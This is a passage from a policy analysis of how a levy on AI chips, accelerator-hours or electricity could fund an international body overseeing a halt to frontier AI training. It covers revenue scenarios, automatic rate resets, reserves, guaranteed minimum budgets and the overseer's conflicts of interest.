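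Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million then running worldwide. If all five used 50 to 60 per cent of their computing for research and training, and a halt ended all of that work, the world would lose 19 to 23 per cent of its accelerator-hours. For the total loss to reach 30 per cent, other companies would have to lose 11 to 18 per cent of theirs.

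The idle chips might also be used for inference. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described an industry that couldn't buy enough computing to meet demand. Owners could also cut their prices a long way before it made sense to switch chips off. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build but only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives roughly 945,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt for a typical mix of Nvidia chips, which puts the cost of running each H100-equivalent at less than 20 cents per hour of use. An owner who could no longer get $2 an hour might therefore still accept 50 cents.

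A levy on cloud revenue would raise less if rental prices fell. If hours rented fell by 30 per cent and prices halved, a percentage charge that had raised $500 million would raise $175 million, while a fixed hourly charge that had raised the same amount would raise $350 million.

Hours could also fall by more than 30 per cent. Customers might lose interest in models that had stopped improving, or the oversight body might limit how fast chips could run. If the halt removed the 30 per cent of hours used for research and training, and inference then shrank by a fifth, total hours would fall by 44 per cent and revenue would be $280 million.

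The share of computing that a halt affects also depends on when it starts, though the evidence is mixed on whether that share is rising or falling. JLL's *2026 Global Data Centre Outlook* says inference could overtake training in 2027, while McKinsey's *The future of AI workloads* projects that it will do so by 2030. If so, a later halt would affect a smaller share of computing. But the leading developers' share of the world's chips may be growing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, while the world total tripled.

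The assumed 25 per cent fall in electricity use is about right for a levy on AI alone. If chips had been busy 60 per cent of the time and those busy hours fell by 30 per cent, AI electricity use would fall by about 19 per cent if the idle chips stayed on, and by up to 30 per cent if operators switched them off. For a levy on all data centres, 25 per cent is too pessimistic. JLL estimates that AI made up only about a quarter of data-centre workloads in 2025, so a fall that large would require almost all AI work to stop. A fall of between 5 and 9 per cent is more consistent with the rest of the scenario, and would leave revenue of about $455 million to $475 million. Revenue would stay that stable mostly because banks and other ordinary users would keep using data centres.

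### The training pauses of 2026

Two AI companies paused some of their training in 2026, which offers a limited check on the scenario. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

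Chip sales kept growing. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July. Revenue rose to $107.6 billion in the next quarter, which covered these pauses. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubling between the second and third quarters, to 2 million H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, more than the $6.8 billion it reportedly spent in all of 2025.

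The pauses are weak evidence of what would happen in a halt, because they were short and partial, and buyers could expect training to resume. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing under long-term contracts, so it would have to pay for many of its chips even if they sat idle. Spending can therefore stay steady while use falls.

A two-week halt to all of OpenAI's research and training, at the company's end-2025 size, would barely have reduced revenue from the levy. A charge of 0.48 cents per chip-hour used would have raised about $840,000 less, and a charge on reserved hours or installed chips would have lost no revenue.

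### Raising the rate automatically

When a base shrinks by a share d, the rate that raises the same money is:

new rate = old rate ÷ (1 − d)

| Base | Rate multiplied by | New rate | Three-year reserve instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | 10 | $270 per H100-equivalent | $1.35 billion |
| Accelerator-hours | 1.43 | 0.69 cents an hour | $450 million |
| Electricity | 1.33 | $1.37 per megawatt-hour | $375 million |
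| Training runs above the cap | No rate works | None | $1.5 billion |

Even the tenfold increase would add only about 0.9 per cent to the price of an H100. Timing is a bigger problem, because if officials reset the rate once a year, the body would have only $50 million for a year before the rate rose. Recovering the missing $450 million in the second year would raise the charge to about $514 per H100-equivalent. Resetting the rate every quarter would shorten the gap.

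A cap of 0.5 per cent of the price of a new chip would also limit the body's funding, because the charge on an H100 could rise only to $155, which would raise about $287 million. Negotiators could allow a higher cap during a halt, but companies would reasonably worry that it would become permanent.

The parties would have to write the formula into the agreement, and each legislature would have to let the rate rise without another vote. The United States does something similar with its Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access. The Federal Communications Commission resets telecommunications companies' contributions every quarter to match the fund's expected costs, and in 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement. But as the revenue subject to the charge has shrunk, the rate has climbed from about 7 per cent in 2001 to more than 30 per cent, which gives companies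 a growing reason to earn revenue that isn't subject to it.

### Reserves and early collection

A reserve would cover the months before a higher rate took effect. For a charge on new chips, three years of protection would require a reserve of $1.35 billion. A 20 per cent surcharge would raise $100 million a year and take more than 13 years to fill the reserve, while doubling the charge to $54 would fill it in less than three years.

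Governments could instead hold the rate at $27 while the industry grew. If deliveries kept rising 2.5-fold a year, the surplus would reach $1.35 billion early in the third year.

To build a reserve, governments would have to begin the levy before the halt. Scher and colleagues describe a staged path in which the US and China track chips, exchange information and test verification methods before imposing limits. The levy could begin during those stages, when the body would probably need less than its full budget. But if a crisis brought the halt forward, the reserve might be almost empty. An announced halt could also lead companies to buy chips early, which would raise more money but leave inspectors with more chips to watch.

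Another method is to collect several years of the installed-chip fee when a chip is sold. Five years at $16.67 would add $83, or about 0.27 per cent of the price of an H100, and would raise $1.54 billion on a year's deliveries of 18.5 million H100-equivalents. The body would spend a fifth of each payment every year and refund the unused part when the owner had the chip destroyed. The payment would cover each new chip's inspections over those years, even if sales then stopped. Owners of chips sold before the scheme began would still have to pay a yearly fee.

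Legislatures would have to accept a body that holds more than twice its yearly budget in reserve. The usual danger is that governments short of money ask for some of the reserve back, or pay smaller contributions until it is gone. The agreement should therefore define when the body may spend the reserve and keep the money out of national treasuries. The reserve would also protect the body only temporarily, and Scher and colleagues expect that a halt could last decades. Permanently covering a yearly gap of $450 million would take a fund of about $11 billion, invested at a return of 4 per cent.

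### Mixing bases and guaranteeing a minimum

Combining bases helps only if some of them survive the halt. If new chips, accelerator-hours, electricity and training runs each supplied a quarter of the budget, the levy would raise $194 million in this scenario, less than accelerator-hours or electricity would raise alone. An even split between installed chips and electricity would raise about $440 million if owners replaced old chips. If sales stayed 90 per cent down, it would raise $265 million in the fifth year, by which time the installed-chip fee alone would have fallen to $154 million.

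Each additional tax base needs its own law, tax returns and auditors. The parties would also have to give up the simple rule that governments charge the same computing only once. A second charge that raises $250 million may be worth these drawbacks, but four charges would be hard to justify.

Governments could also guarantee the oversight body a minimum budget through assessed contributions. The body would spend levy revenue first, and member states would cover any gap. If they covered the $450 million shortfall from lower chip sales, the compromise scale for national shares discussed earlier would cost the US about $210 million, China about $70 million and everyone else about $170 million. If only the members of the Executive Council paid, as Scher and colleagues propose, an even split would cost the US and China $225 million each.

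A guarantee costs nothing until it is needed, so finance ministries may find it easier to accept than a reserve. But they would have to pay just as the halt reduced their tax revenue from AI companies. In the US, Congress would have to approve the money in advance or vote on it during the shortage. Member states have paid the IAEA late, which suggests the body should also hold at least a year's spending in cash. Parties can leave the agreement with 12 months' notice, and the guarantee should bind them until the notice expires.

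### An overseer that gains from growth

The oversight body would influence the size of its own tax base. Under the agreement, it approves chip transfers, proposes changes to the training limits, exempts activities it considers safe, and decides when a site must switch off its chips. Members of the Executive Council can veto its decisions, but the body's staff would prepare most of them.

| Decision | New chips | Accelerator-hours | Installed chips |
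|---|---|---|---|
| Allow 1 million more H100-equivalents | Gains $27 million, or $270 million at the higher rate | Gains $25 million a year | Gains $17 million a year |
| Switch off a site with 100,000 | No direct effect | Loses $2.5 million a year | No direct effect |

Raising the rate to protect the budget makes this conflict worse. At $270 per chip, allowing another million chips would bring in more than half the body's yearly budget. Under an installed-chip fee, the same decision would bring in $17 million, and switching off a site wouldn't reduce the body's revenue. The fee still gives managers a slight reason to want owners to keep old chips rather than destroy them.

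Resetting the levy rate each year to match a fixed budget removes most of what the oversight body would gain by allowing more chip production. But if the rate has already reached its maximum and the body is about to dismiss inspectors, revenue from any extra chips would save jobs. A reserve or a guaranteed minimum income would make the body's decisions easier to trust because it could afford to refuse more production. The agreement could also separate the staff who advise on production limits from those who manage the budget, and require the body to publish how each major decision affected its revenue.

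The oversight body's staff could have a reason to prolong the halt, since their jobs might end with it. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting restrictions only after conditions such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. People can disagree about whether such a record exists. Governments should decide when to lift the restrictions, with independent scientific advice, and guaranteed severance pay would give inspectors less to lose by answering honestly.

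The Executive Council's members would have a much larger financial interest in the industry's growth than the oversight body would. At the federal tax rate of 21 per cent, each additional $10 billion of chipmakers' taxable profit could bring the US Treasury up to $2.1 billion, more than four times the body's yearly budget. The levy can't remove that incentive, but a rule requiring the US and China to agree on any increase in production might limit its effect, as long as each government worries more about the other's chips than it wants the revenue from its own.
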